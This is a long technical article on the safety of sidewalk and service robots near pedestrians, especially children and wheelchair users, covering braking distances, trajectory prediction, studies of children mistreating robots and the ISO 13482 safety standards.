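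The guarantee no longer holds if a child runs faster than the assumed limit. If the maker of a sidewalk robot assumes a limit of 1.6 meters per second, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second starts to react when the child is 2.7 meters away. A child running at 3 meters per second reaches it about 0.6 seconds later, while it is still moving at almost 0.9 meters per second. They collide at 3.9 meters per second instead of the 3.0 if the robot had stopped, with about two thirds more energy. Under RSS, the robot is not at fault, because it obeyed the rules under the stated assumption. RSS is therefore useful for checking whether the software did what its designers intended, but it can't justify the assumption.

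Calling a speed "reasonably foreseeable" should therefore require more than finding it in a factory standard. An average six-year-old can sprint at almost 4 meters per second, and anyone who sends a robot past a primary school can foresee that some children will sprint. On a fenced office campus at night, 1.6 meters per second might be defensible for most encounters, though an employee may still run for a bus. A specification should state the speed, where it applies and the evidence for it, so that others can challenge it.

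### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping may not be safe on a road crossing, although a robot at rest counts as safe in all these calculations. A robot that stops for a pedestrian halfway across can still be there when the signal changes, and a driver may then brake or swerve, as the bus driver in Tallinn had to do when a robot was in the road. Moving very slowly also keeps the robot in the road longer. A ten-meter crossing takes about 7 seconds at 1.5 meters per second but 20 seconds at 0.5.

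A robot must plan for interruptions before it decides to cross a road. It should start only if it can expect to finish in time and has free space on the far side. If someone steps in front of it, it should pause and then continue to whichever curb it can reach safely. Reversing is sometimes right, but the robot must check behind it first, as the Arizona State University accident shows. The draft revision of ISO's service robot standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), contains no requirements for taking part in road traffic.

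A stationary robot on a curb ramp can trap a wheelchair user in the road, as Emily Ackerman reported in Pittsburgh. A robot should have no planned stops on ramps or in other narrow passages, and should wait a few meters back before crossing. If it does get stuck there, it should back away slowly once it has confirmed that the space behind it is clear, because its normal protective stop would keep it in the person's way for as long as they are near.

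Stopping can also cause or prolong an injury. If a wheel is on a child's foot, locking the brakes keeps the weight there, so someone must be able to lift or roll the robot off. People walking close behind a robot may trip over it when it brakes suddenly. A robot that loses power on a slope needs brakes that engage automatically, or it may roll.

Cutting the power is often the most dangerous way to stop a humanoid, because the robot may fall on anyone within a distance of about its own height. Even if a humanoid 1.4 meters tall could stop walking as quickly as the wheeled robot stops, its designer would have to add 1.4 meters to the separation distance in the worked example, bringing it to 5.6 meters for the running child.

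The alternative is to keep the power on while the robot crouches or sits down. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and two seconds to get down, a child running at 3 meters per second can cover 6.9 meters in that time. Standing still and balancing is quicker, but if someone bumps into the robot, it may have to take a sudden step, which could land on a small child's foot. A robot dog has less far to fall and can usually lie down sooner, though a toddler's hand may be underneath.

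## Predicting movement and noticing when the prediction fails

A robot that allows for everything people could physically do often has no safe route. While the robot in the earlier examples brakes from 1.5 meters per second, a walking adult can reach any point within about 1.7 meters, so one adult in the middle of a 3.2-meter-wide corridor blocks its full width. Planning a route requires looking further ahead, and after 4.8 seconds the same adult could be anywhere within 7.7 meters. Most robots that move among people therefore also predict where each person is likely to go.

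### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. In complex enough surroundings, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes pointless maneuvers. Worst-case regions can cause this, and so can cautious forecasts. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that if the software draws a generous area around each person's likely path, the areas together may cover every way through the crowd.

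A robot's performance declines in crowds before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which the robot froze at 0.55. In a ten-meter stretch of the 3.2-meter-wide corridor, those densities mean about 6 and 18 people.

Trautman and Krause concluded that freezing had little to do with the forecasts for individual people or the uncertainty in them. Even if the robot knew everyone's exact path, a dense crowd might leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because others make room, so the planner has to model how people will respond to the robot. *Frozone* (2020) also reports that freezing is hard to avoid above a certain density unless people cooperate. Its method steers the robot away from places where pedestrians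 are likely to hem it in, and is meant for crowds of up to one person per square meter.

A planner that relies on cooperation works only if bystanders make room. The airport travelers stepped aside for the cleaning robots, but a toddler might not, and a blind man who hasn't noticed the robot might not either. If the robot heads for a gap that nobody opens, it has to brake in time to avoid hitting anyone.

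### From constant velocity to learned predictors

The simplest forecast assumes that people keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. If p is a person's position and v their velocity, the forecast for τ seconds ahead is p + vτ. This works well for a second or so when someone is walking steadily down a corridor. But if an adult walking at 1.3 meters per second turns around, the forecast can be off by up to 5.2 meters after two seconds.

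The *social force model*, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995, treats people as if forces were pushing and pulling them:

F = f_des + Σ f_soc + Σ f_bnd

The desired force f_des pulls the walker toward their destination at their preferred speed. Each person nearby adds a repulsive force f_soc, and each wall or other boundary adds a repulsive force f_bnd. In a common version, the push from another person at distance d is:

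f_soc = α × exp(−d/β)

Here α sets the strength of the force and β how quickly it fades with distance. Engineers can use the model to forecast people's movements or to steer the robot as if it were a pedestrian. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) uses it for steering. With the paper's settings, a person 5 meters away exerts a virtual force of 13 newtons on the robot, and a person 1 meter away exerts 108. The robot's target speed falls as the forces add up. Without the force from walls, it drops from a maximum of 2.0 meters per second to 1.8 with the person at 5 meters and 0.9 with the person at 1 meter.

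This force depends only on distance, so a child running toward the robot has the same effect as one standing still at the same distance. A second version replaces distance with *time to collision*, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With the settings in the same study, the target speed is still 1.8 meters per second when a collision is two seconds away, but it falls to 0.7 at one and a half seconds and practically zero at one second.

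A force based on time to collision vanishes when the robot is exactly alongside a child who is standing still, however close the child is, because the gap is no longer closing. The force returns only once the child has started to move toward the robot.

Learned predictors are neural networks trained on recorded pedestrian paths. They learn patterns such as how two people avoid each other, and many produce several possible paths for each person. The standard test gives the network 3.2 seconds of movement and has it forecast the next 4.8 seconds. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) also applies this test to data recorded by a robot on a campus in Linz. A child who has just run out of a doorway has no 3.2-second history, and at 3 meters per second would run 9.6 meters while the software collected one.

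### Trials with real robots

Jafari, Tsai and Liu tested whether prediction makes a robot safer or more comfortable to meet. Their wheeled robot and a volunteer started about 30 meters apart in a hallway 3.2 meters wide and moved toward each other. The volunteers were ten men with an average age of 22.9, recruited through a mechanical engineering department. The researchers told them to react as if the robot were a bicycle on a sidewalk. Each man met the robot five times with each of four methods: forces based on distance or on time to collision, each with and without prediction. The predictive versions averaged the forces over the next two seconds, assuming constant velocities.

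The robot recorded the shortest time to collision, its average speed within 5 meters of the man, how close it came to him and how sharply it turned. The men rated comfort, smoothness, distance and speed on a five-point scale. Using time to collision clearly improved the safety measures. Prediction changed those measures little and made no statistically significant difference to any rating. When the robot used time to collision, it nearly stopped just before reaching the man, which some participants took for hesitation and found uncomfortable.

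Prediction had little chance to help in these trials. One man walking steadily down a hallway is easy to anticipate, and the time to collision already contains most of the information a constant-velocity forecast would add. The researchers also reused settings they had tuned for the versions without prediction.

*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) describes a related experiment without prediction, involving 22 men and 10 women aged 23 to 41. When the robot used time to collision, it kept an average minimum distance of 0.99 meters, compared with 0.73 meters when it used distance, and the median comfort rating was 4 instead of 3. Participants gave higher comfort ratings when a hidden operator steered the robot at a constant 1.4 meters per second, probably because it moved more smoothly.

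The robot completed all 320 autonomous passes without a collision. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a collision rate as high as one in 107 encounters. This bound applies only to adults like those tested, because neither experiment included children or older people.

### Whose movements the data describe

The most common training and test data for learned predictors are the ETH and UCY recordings. They show people outside a hotel, a light rail station and shops, and on a university campus, according to *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Based on Social Interactions Learning With Random Weights* (2025). Each record in that paper's version contains only a time, a pedestrian number and coordinates, so it doesn't show the pedestrian's age or whether they use a mobility aid. Guo, Ni and colleagues still trained their robot's predictor on these recordings in *CoCoNav* (2026).

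Other datasets also have gaps. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses 5,195 paths from a light festival in Lyon, where the crowd averaged only 0.62 meters per second. *PeRoI* (2025) has 18,669 paths of people avoiding, ignoring or approaching robots, but they were recorded during peak working hours, when many children are at school.

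Researchers may also filter out unusual movement. *Spontaneous gait synchronisation in the wild* (2025), a study of how people walk in step, kept only paths with an average speed between 0.5 and 3 meters per second. That range suits a study of walking, but a predictor trained on the remaining paths would have no examples of a sprinting six-year-old or a very slow old woman.

The CAT dataset, from *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026), is a recent exception. It covers 4,048 pedestrians in six places and labels children, people accompanying a child, phone users and people using personal mobility devices. Children made up 16.5% of the pedestrians at one site, OCT Harbour, while a university canteen had none. The children at OCT Harbour moved at an average of 0.86 meters per second, compared with 0.85 for adults. Many were probably walking with their parents, and a short dash has little effect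 on an average. A predictor trained on this data could learn to predict adult walking speeds for children, even though an average three-year-old can run more than three times as fast.

Data on people with disabilities are also scarce. *PMMA* describes itself as the first public dataset that supports tracking users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes in real outdoor conditions. *Text to Blind Motion* (2024) recorded the body movements of blind pedestrians, which vary with experience and with the use of a cane or guide dog. It found that existing motion models had fundamental trouble generalizing to these movements.

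There is some evidence that including a group in the training data helps models predict how that group moves. *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (2026) studied bicycle trips in Jersey City and found that models trained mostly on younger riders overestimated how widely riders aged 65 and over traveled. Models trained on older riders came much closer. But trips across a city are very different from steps around a robot, and there still seems to be no dataset that labels children moving near robots.

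### Widening the forecast when someone doesn't fit

A robot can't know in advance whether its model suits the person in front of it, but it can compare each forecast with what the person does next. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built this into the forecast itself. Their model assumes that a person is heading for a known goal and assigns each possible step u a probability:

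P(u) = exp(β × Q(u)) / Σ exp(β × Q(u′))

The sum covers all possible steps u′. Q(u) is the negative of the total distance the person would travel by taking step u and then going straight to the goal, so a detour lowers it. β represents confidence in the model. If β is high, almost all the probability goes to the direct path, and if it is near zero, every direction is about equally likely. After each step, the software uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the values of β that best explain what the person did.

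Suppose a girl is walking toward a goal 5 meters away and can step 1 meter forward, back, left or right. The software uses only two possible values of β, 2 and 0.05. She walks straight ahead at first, so the software puts 90% of the weight on β = 2, but then she turns around.

| | Weight on high confidence | Next step toward the goal | Next step away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she turns | 90% | 75% | 4% |
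| After one step back | 36% | 46% | 16% |
| After two steps back | 3% | 28% | 23% |

Two unexpected steps by a person are enough to make the forecast spread almost evenly in all directions, and the robot then gives that person more room. The robot responds the same way to people who obstruct it on purpose, because the forecast widens whatever their reason for departing from the model.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones. When walkers went around a coffee spill that was not in the model, the drone with adjustable confidence generally stayed farther from them and arrived sooner than the drones with fixed high or low confidence. When walkers headed for an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

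The wider forecast spreads in every direction, but only as far as the assumed speed allows. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people either stand still or walk at about 1 meter per second, and estimated walking speed from recent movement. A child who starts running can leave the forecast area before the estimate adjusts. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) goes further by widening the range of possible movements when confidence is low, but someone still has to set the outer limit of that range.

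Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, sped up the method enough to update forecasts for one person about 125 times a second. They tested it on a robot with up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 meters. Even at that density, about one person per 10 square meters, the forecasts filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. The researchers therefore excluded fast movement from the forecasts for anyone the camera saw standing still. The robot could then get around, but it had some near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behavior. Excluding fast movement this way would be a poor choice near a school, where a child may stand watching a robot and then suddenly run at it.

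### Error margins from past data

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around a forecast, based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose an engineer has 19 past forecasts of where adults would be one second later and wants a margin that holds 90% of the time. She sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because 90% of 20 (the 19 past forecasts plus the new one) is 18. If that error is 0.4 meters, the next person will be within 0.4 meters of the forecast position with a probability of at least 90%. The method works whatever the distribution of the errors, but the new person has to be like a random draw from the same group as the other 19, so a margin based on adults may not hold for children. If a child is expected to keep walking at 1 meter per second but runs ahead at 3, the forecast is off by 2 meters after one second, five times the margin.

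Adding children to the data doesn't fully solve this, because the guarantee is an average over everyone. Suppose the data has 950 adults and 50 children. A 90% margin may fail for 100 of these 1,000 people, so it can fail for every child and 50 adults and still meet the guarantee.

Adaptive versions adjust the margin during operation. In a simple one with a target of 90%, the margin might grow by 9 centimeters after each miss and shrink by 1 centimeter after each success. If a child darts about and every forecast is wrong by 2 meters, the margin takes 18 misses to grow from 0.4 meters to 2 meters. At four forecasts a second, that is 4.5 seconds, enough for the child to run more than 13 meters. Larger adjustments widen the margin faster but make it fluctuate more.

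Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, simulated a robot crossing a 12-by-12-meter area with 20 people in it. When streams of people crossed its path in a way it had not met in training, circular margins meant to hold 90% of the time held only 52% of the time at one of the moments reported. Elliptical margins, which stretch in the direction of the largest errors, held 74% of the time at that moment. The software also capped the size of the margins so that the robot could keep moving, and this cap alone removes the formal guarantee.

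Changes in speed caused more collisions than changes in direction. In a familiar crowd, the robot with elliptical margins collided on 2.2% of its trips. When three quarters of the people sped up from 0.8 to 1.8 times their preferred speed, its collision rate rose to 24.3%. The rate for an earlier method rose from 2.7% to 30.1%. People in the simulation normally moved at about 1 meter per second, so even the faster ones were much slower than a running child.

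A designer can also make the margin large enough to allow for some change in the prediction errors. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind, provided that the new errors differ from the old ones by no more than a chosen bound. To choose that bound, the designer has to estimate how much the errors will differ between, for example, a university campus and a playground.

### A simple limit underneath the forecast

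Any forecast can fail, so engineers can add a simpler check that doesn't depend on it. The robot then uses the forecast to plan a smooth, efficient route and avoid startling anyone, while the check uses measured positions and the separation formula to slow or stop the robot when someone gets too close. If the forecast is wrong, the robot may take a clumsy route or brake hard, but the check should still stop it before contact.

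CoCoNav similarly separates planning from checking, although its check still uses forecasts. One program proposes a route, and another tests it against conformal margins. If the route fails, the robot looks for an acceptable way to slow down, wait or turn, and brakes if it finds none. The design does not assume that braking is safe. It separately counts moments when no maneuver passed the test and moments when tracking missed someone, and both counts weaken its guarantee. Each setting had only ten trials. With up to 12 simulated pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in at least eight of them and came too close to someone in at most one.

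A check can also account for how fast danger is approaching. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) rejects some movements that are still outside the unsafe zone but lead toward it too quickly.

The main objection to the layered design is that the inner limit still needs an assumed top speed for people. If the maker allows for running children, the robot again nearly freezes around people, however good its forecasts are. Allowing only for walking adults lets the robot from the earlier examples pass a person one meter away at about 0.43 meters per second, but the limit then doesn't cover a running child.

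Adults' comfort is no guide to this choice. In the hallway trials, operators also drove the robot past people about a meter away at 2.8 meters per second, more than six times the speed that the limit for a walking adult would allow, and the median comfort rating was still 4 out of 5.

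## How children and other bystanders behave toward robots

A child may find a robot so interesting that they walk up to it, stand in its way or hit it to see what happens. Adults mostly step aside, although some can't. Most prediction software assumes that the people near a robot are going somewhere and would rather not touch it.

### The shopping mall studies

The best-known observations come from a 2015 study by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. The researchers had Robovie 2, a remotely operated robot with a head and arms, patrol a shopping complex in Osaka, Japan. When someone blocked the robot, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they stayed, it went the other way. Some children blocked it on purpose, particularly when they were in groups and unsupervised. They often went on to hit and kick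 it, and a couple of times a child struck its head with a bottle.

The researchers used these observations to build a simulation and a statistical model that estimated the likelihood of such an episode. The model used how long the interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were around, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 meters, the height used to distinguish children from adults. When the estimated risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult might step in. According to *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024), this reduced the number of episodes, but the robot had to interrupt its work each time.

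A limit of 1.4 meters is about the average height of a ten-year-old, so the rule classifies many 12-year-olds as protective adults. It also classifies most wheelchair users as children, because they are shorter than that when seated. Finally, the rule sends the robot toward a crowd, where the robot has the least room to stop.

In a second study at the mall, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues observed for 13 days and interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously mistreated the robot, including by physical contact. Most said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. IEEE Spectrum reports that 17 of the children called the robot human-like and three called it machine-like. Half thought their behavior was stressful or painful for the robot.

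Making a robot seem more alive is unlikely to protect it, since many of these children hit the robot even though they believed it could suffer. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers spoke only to children who had already attacked the robot. Some of the children may also have said what they thought an adult wanted to hear.

### From one child to a group

Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, examined how children's abuse of robots escalates. They followed nine children who had seriously mistreated a robot, from the first encounter until they left, and identified four stages: approaching, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then used larger samples to examine what accompanied each step.

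In 12 hours of data covering 522 children, a child was more likely to approach the robot if other children were present. When one child mildly abused the robot, another was more likely to do so too, and the same was true of physical abuse. A further 40 hours of data included 363 children who physically abused the robot, about nine an hour. These children were more likely to go on to severe abuse when another child joined in or others encouraged them.

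These are correlations, and friends who go to the mall together may simply be alike. But they fit Nomura's interview findings, and they suggest that an operator should act when the first child blocks the robot. Children in a group are also at greater risk, because they can surround the robot and leave it no clear way out, and if they push it over, it may fall on one of them.

### The robot that hid in its shell

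Researchers from Naver Labs and two South Korean universities tried taking away the reward for mistreating a robot. Their robot Shelly, which they presented in 2018, looks like a tortoise and is big enough for five to seven children to play with at once. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, vibration sensors in the shell detect touches and blows. When a child hits, kicks or lifts the robot, it pulls in its head and limbs and keeps them in for 14 seconds. The researchers told the children about this beforehand.

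Children abused the robot significantly less when it hid for 14 seconds than when it didn't hide. Hiding for only seven seconds increased abuse, because the children treated the hiding as a reward. When the robot hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and left. *Designing Shelly* therefore recommends a pause long enough to discourage hitting but short enough to keep children engaged.

A delivery robot does not need to keep children engaged, so the 28-second result, a failure for Shelly, might suit it best. A robot that stops when a child jumps in front of it and sets off as soon as the child steps aside is closer to the seven-second version, because it reacts quickly and reliably and the child can trigger the reaction again. The comparison is loose, because Shelly could withdraw its lights and moving limbs, whereas a delivery robot has little to withdraw except its movement.

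Other children helped enforce Shelly's rule. Jason Choi, one of the robot's designers, told IEEE Spectrum that children who wanted to keep playing complained when someone's hitting made the robot hide. The peer influence that Yamada and colleagues observed worked in the opposite direction. Choi also said that most two- to four-year-olds had no clear idea that hitting the robot was wrong until their parents told them, so a consequence that depends on understanding a rule may not work at that age.

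### Why attraction is a safety problem

The robot in the earlier braking examples needs a gap of 4.2 meters to stop before a running child reaches it, and a child who has come to pat it is already much closer than that. With a child so near, the robot could barely move if it had to be sure of stopping before contact. A robot whose friendly face and cheerful voice attract children therefore either stands still much of the time or drives among them without being sure of stopping in time. A performance like the one in Xinjiang makes this worse because it is meant to draw an audience.

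Children also go where designers don't expect them. In an experiment by Nishiwaki and colleagues, children often walked directly behind or beside the robot, which reacted only to people in front of it. A robot that reverses without checking, as the one at Arizona State University apparently did, could knock down a child following it. One child in the experiment lay down in front of the robot and pretended to sleep. A flat laser scan might pass over much of a small child lying down.

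Children may treat a robot that always yields as a toy, but making the robot yield less can't solve this. Any bluff, such as creeping forward to make a child move, relies on the threat of a collision and fails if the child doesn't understand that threat. The designer can change only how interesting the stop looks, how long it lasts and who comes to help.

### Stopping, retreating, speaking, calling staff and fencing

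Nishiwaki and colleagues tested whether an angry robot would discourage children from blocking it. Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each spent four six-minute breaks in a room with a patrolling Robovie-II. The robot only made calm requests to move in one break and showed "furious", "quiet" or "scolding" anger in the others. A student working with the researchers encouraged the child to stand in the robot's way and then withdrew to a corner.

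The robot's anger was a score from 0 to 100 that rose by two points for every second of obstruction and fell by half a point for every second without it. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95, so if the score started at zero, a child had to block the robot for 32.5 seconds to hear the first angry words and 47.5 seconds to hear the strongest.

Furious anger reduced the average number of obstructions by 37%, from 4.65 to 2.91. Quiet and scolding anger had no significant effect, and no version significantly changed the total time the children spent blocking the robot. Some kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did. Thirteen of the 23 later said they were curious or amused. One explained, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say."

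The furious robot also spun from side to side and swung its arm as if to shake the child off. Moving limbs near a child's head is a poor way to make an encounter safer, even if it looks convincing. Nishiwaki and colleagues say that robots should avoid scaring people unnecessarily, and that whether robots should express anger at all is still open to debate. A shouting robot may also startle someone who did nothing, such as an old man walking past.

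| Response | Evidence | Main safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop briefly, then continue | Shelly's seven-second pause increased abuse | Each restart can surprise a child who is still close |
| Stop for longer | Shelly's 14-second pause reduced abuse, and children left after 28 seconds | The robot may block someone who can't go around it |
| Retreat toward adults | Fewer episodes in the Osaka mall | The robot moves while children are close, and toward a crowd |
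| Speak politely or sound a warning | Often failed in Osaka, and warning sounds did not effectively reduce abuse of Naver Labs' service robot AROUND | The sound may attract or startle people |
| Speak angrily | 37% fewer obstructions in the laboratory, but no significant change in their total duration | Frightens children, and gestures can hit them |
| Call staff | Staff can intervene directly, but the studies give no measured effect | Help may arrive too late |
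| Fence off the area | Long experience in factories, but no trial in these studies | Impossible on a sidewalk |

Researchers disagree about whether retreating reduces abuse. Choi says earlier research found that escaping and verbal warnings excite curiosity and encourage more abuse, while Nishiwaki and colleagues say that escaping tends to reduce the number of episodes. Both could be right, because the Osaka robot went to places where adults could intervene, so episodes could become rarer even if the children were just as interested. Children would probably chase a robot that retreated into an empty corridor.

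Staff are most useful before a group forms, but they have to be nearby. Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that constant supervision often defeats the purpose of using a robot. They cite laboratory studies in which onlookers were prompted to defend a robot by its emotional reactions or those of other robots. Those tests used small robots and only two people at a time, so they are weak evidence of how onlookers would act in a crowded mall.

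The evidence best supports having a sidewalk robot stop without speaking or gesturing, then wait longer if the same child keeps blocking its way. If that fails, the robot should alert a person. In a shop or at a show, a fence is simpler and doesn't depend on how children react.

### How passers-by make room

Adults on busy streets treat robots differently. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) followed commercial delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. The robots had been running there for more than a year, so the novelty had largely worn off. People consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid them. When someone was in the way, a robot sounded a car horn or played the polite request in the study's title.

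In the busier district, which draws about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, most people walked fast, often while on the phone, and few looked down. The robots were only about knee-high to a man, and near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. The study gives no count of these, but it shows that adults with good eyesight can fail to notice a robot. At lunchtime, office workers filled the streets and the robots frequently stopped and honked. In the afternoon, children on their way home from school waved at the robots.

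The robots honked only at people and stayed silent when a dog, a banner, a delivery box or another robot blocked them. Their software apparently distinguished people from other obstacles and made the robots honk to get people to move. Developers could have used the same ability to make the robots wait longer or choose another path.

Researchers use the term *accommodation work* for the small adjustments passers-by make so that a robot can get through. Brown and colleagues describe it in several studies of delivery robots, including one in Tallinn in which people helped robots that were stuck in snow. The company gets this work for free, and the work makes the robot look more capable than it is, since a trip without a collision may have depended on dozens of people stepping aside.

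Brown and colleagues use the term *halting problem* for stops that people can't interpret, such as the cleaning robot's stop at the airport. An agile adult can wait a moment, start around the robot and change course if it moves, but someone who needs several seconds to turn has to guess correctly the first time whether it will move.

### People who cannot step aside

In interviews with Han and colleagues, 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of whom used wheelchairs, described what making room for delivery robots would mean for them. The researchers showed them videos and pictures of the robots and asked how they would respond, so most of the answers concern imagined encounters.

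Nine people shared one manual wheelchair user's fear of having to go down off the sidewalk and not being able to get back up. Some said they would back up or leave the sidewalk, and others would go onto grass or uneven ground, take shelter by a building or change their route. One explained that a power wheelchair can "sink into the grass, especially if it's raining". A robot that an able-bodied person could sidestep in half a second can therefore force a wheelchair user to take a detour or go into the road.

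A stopped robot can still be in the way. Three participants worried that one would stop exactly where their wheelchair was heading, and changing direction in a manual chair takes effort and careful steering. Large robots took up more room and caused more fear, but one participant warned that a wheelchair user might not see a small one in time. Fourteen of the 15 participants reacted negatively to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk, partly because they couldn't judge whether the gaps were wide enough or what the robots would do next.

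Although 80% of participants were interested in using delivery robots, one said he might knock a robot over if it was in his way. A specification that classifies everyone who pushes a robot as a vandal would misclassify someone trying to reach a curb ramp.

Blind pedestrians may not know when a robot needs room. Han and colleagues cite a study by Bhat and Zhao in which people with visual impairments described mobile robots as "dangerous" and as "unfamiliar moving obstacles", because their behavior was unpredictable and their intentions unclear. A blind pedestrian who hears a robot's horn knows that something is there, but not which way to step or whether the robot has stopped. A deaf person may not hear the horn at all. Han and colleagues also cite observations from a U.S. city in which dogs barked or lunged at delivery robots, and even a brief reaction from a guide dog could disorient its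 owner.

There is much less evidence on older people. Han and colleagues' interviewees were 32.5 years old on average, and the oldest was 52. The volunteers in the hallway trials described earlier were no older than 41. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin spoke to elderly people who collect recyclables on the street, and found that people who spent much of their day there were generally not bothered by the robots. But those people knew the robots well and were fit enough to work outdoors, so their experience may not apply to a frail visitor.

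Suppose a robot 60 centimeters wide comes up behind an old woman at 1.5 meters per second and sounds its horn from 3 meters away. Without braking, it would reach her in two seconds. If she needs one second to understand the sound and then shuffles sideways at 0.3 meters per second, she moves 30 centimeters, roughly half the distance she needs to get clear. The robot can stop within about a meter, but she doesn't know that. She may hurry, twist around and fall without being touched, and a record of collisions would not include her fall.

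For people like her, the robot should slow down and leave a gap before making any sound, and should never require them to move quickly. If the sidewalk is too narrow to pass, it should follow at their pace.

### Whether bystanders should notice the robot

Designers disagree about how much attention a robot should seek from bystanders. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, argue that passers-by can help when a robot can't identify what is in front of it, and that involving them may improve public acceptance. They built a robot resembling a delivery robot, with a pair of lenses that opened when it supposedly couldn't identify an object. Anyone who looked inside saw a picture of the object and a request for help, which they could answer aloud.

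A hidden operator drove the robot, and the team staged situations where it got stuck at three locations over nine days. At first, most people walked past, paying little attention. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and nodded, then a two-note beep when the flagpole didn't significantly increase engagement. They had avoided spoken requests because people in an earlier laboratory study found them impolite, and because bystanders have no obligation to help.

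Brown and colleagues want robots to fit into public life by adjusting to the people around them, so that nobody has to work out what a robot is doing. One of Han and colleagues' interviewees warned that robots would "quickly fall out of favor" if dealing with them took people much time.

The safety case against seeking attention is stronger where children are likely to be present. The lenses rely on curiosity, a main reason the children in Osaka gave for mistreating a robot. They also require adults to bend down, which brings their faces level with a machine about to move again. The low response at the start is also a practical problem, because a robot that needs a stranger's help to get off a crossing may not get it in time.

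But a robot that people can ignore must still be noticeable, or it will cause more of the near-collisions seen in Seoul. A tall, still flag and a low, steady sound could make it noticeable without giving people much to play with. Nine of the people Han and colleagues interviewed wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching.

Several people wanted a button or voice command that would send the robot off the sidewalk. This would help a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot, but a ten-year-old would soon discover it and play with it. The designer could discourage play by making the response slow and dull, and by having the robot contact a remote operator after repeated use. A few wasted trips would be acceptable if a trapped person could get out.

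## What safety standards require

Crash tests and stopping formulas show how a robot can harm a child. Safety standards partly define how much of that risk a maker may bring onto a sidewalk. Expert committees write the standards, national standards bodies vote on them, and compliance is voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires it.

### How a safety standard works

ISO 12100, the most general machinery standard, explains how to assess and reduce the risks of any machine. Other standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, such as ISO 13855, which covers the placement of sensors. ISO 13482 covers one kind of machine, the service robot, and takes precedence where it differs from the general standards.

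ISO's 2024 draft of the new edition lists hazards and, under most of them, has headings for three kinds of remedy (design, safeguarding and information) and for verification and validation. If a delivery robot is too quiet to notice, for example, the maker might give it a tall, bright body, add a low sound that starts when someone is near, explain the sound in the manual, and then test whether volunteers notice the robot in time. In the draft, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a maker can conform without following any of the recommendations.

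The maker must also decide how reliable each safety function must be. The draft bases this on how severe an injury could be, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether the person could avoid the harm. The last estimate depends on the assumed user model. Under ISO 13849-1, the general standard behind this approach, a function that protects people from frequent exposure to a serious injury needs performance level d if they can avoid the harm and level e, the highest, if they can hardly avoid it. An engineer would therefore choose d if the assumed user is an agile adult but e if it is a toddler.

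The limit on dangerous failures is ten times stricter at level e than at level d. For a fleet of 3,000 robots running ten hours a day, level d allows up to 11 dangerous failures of that function a year, and level e about one. ISO 13482 lists required performance in its own annex, so its results can differ from this example, but the manufacturer still has to judge which bystanders could get out of the robot's way.

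In the European Union, once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. The maker may use another method but then has to justify it without this presumption. Authorities can still act against a robot built to a listed standard if they have evidence that it is dangerous.

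The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. The draft of ISO 13482 has no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so a delivery robot that met it would have no presumption of conformity for how it crosses a street.

### Which robots ISO 13482 covers

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of "personal care robots": mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. BSI, the British standards body, offers a companion guide, ISO/TR 23482-2, that extends the standard's use to all service robots and helps designers with little experience of risk assessment.

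The new edition covers service robots in general, including wearable ones, at work and at home. It drops the clauses on person carriers, the category that best fits the Qolo mobility device used in the EPFL crash tests. The edition's speed limit is 20 kilometers per hour, so the newer Serve robot, with a top speed of nearly 18, would fall just within it.

Other exclusions leave out many robots that the public meets. The table applies them to typical machines.

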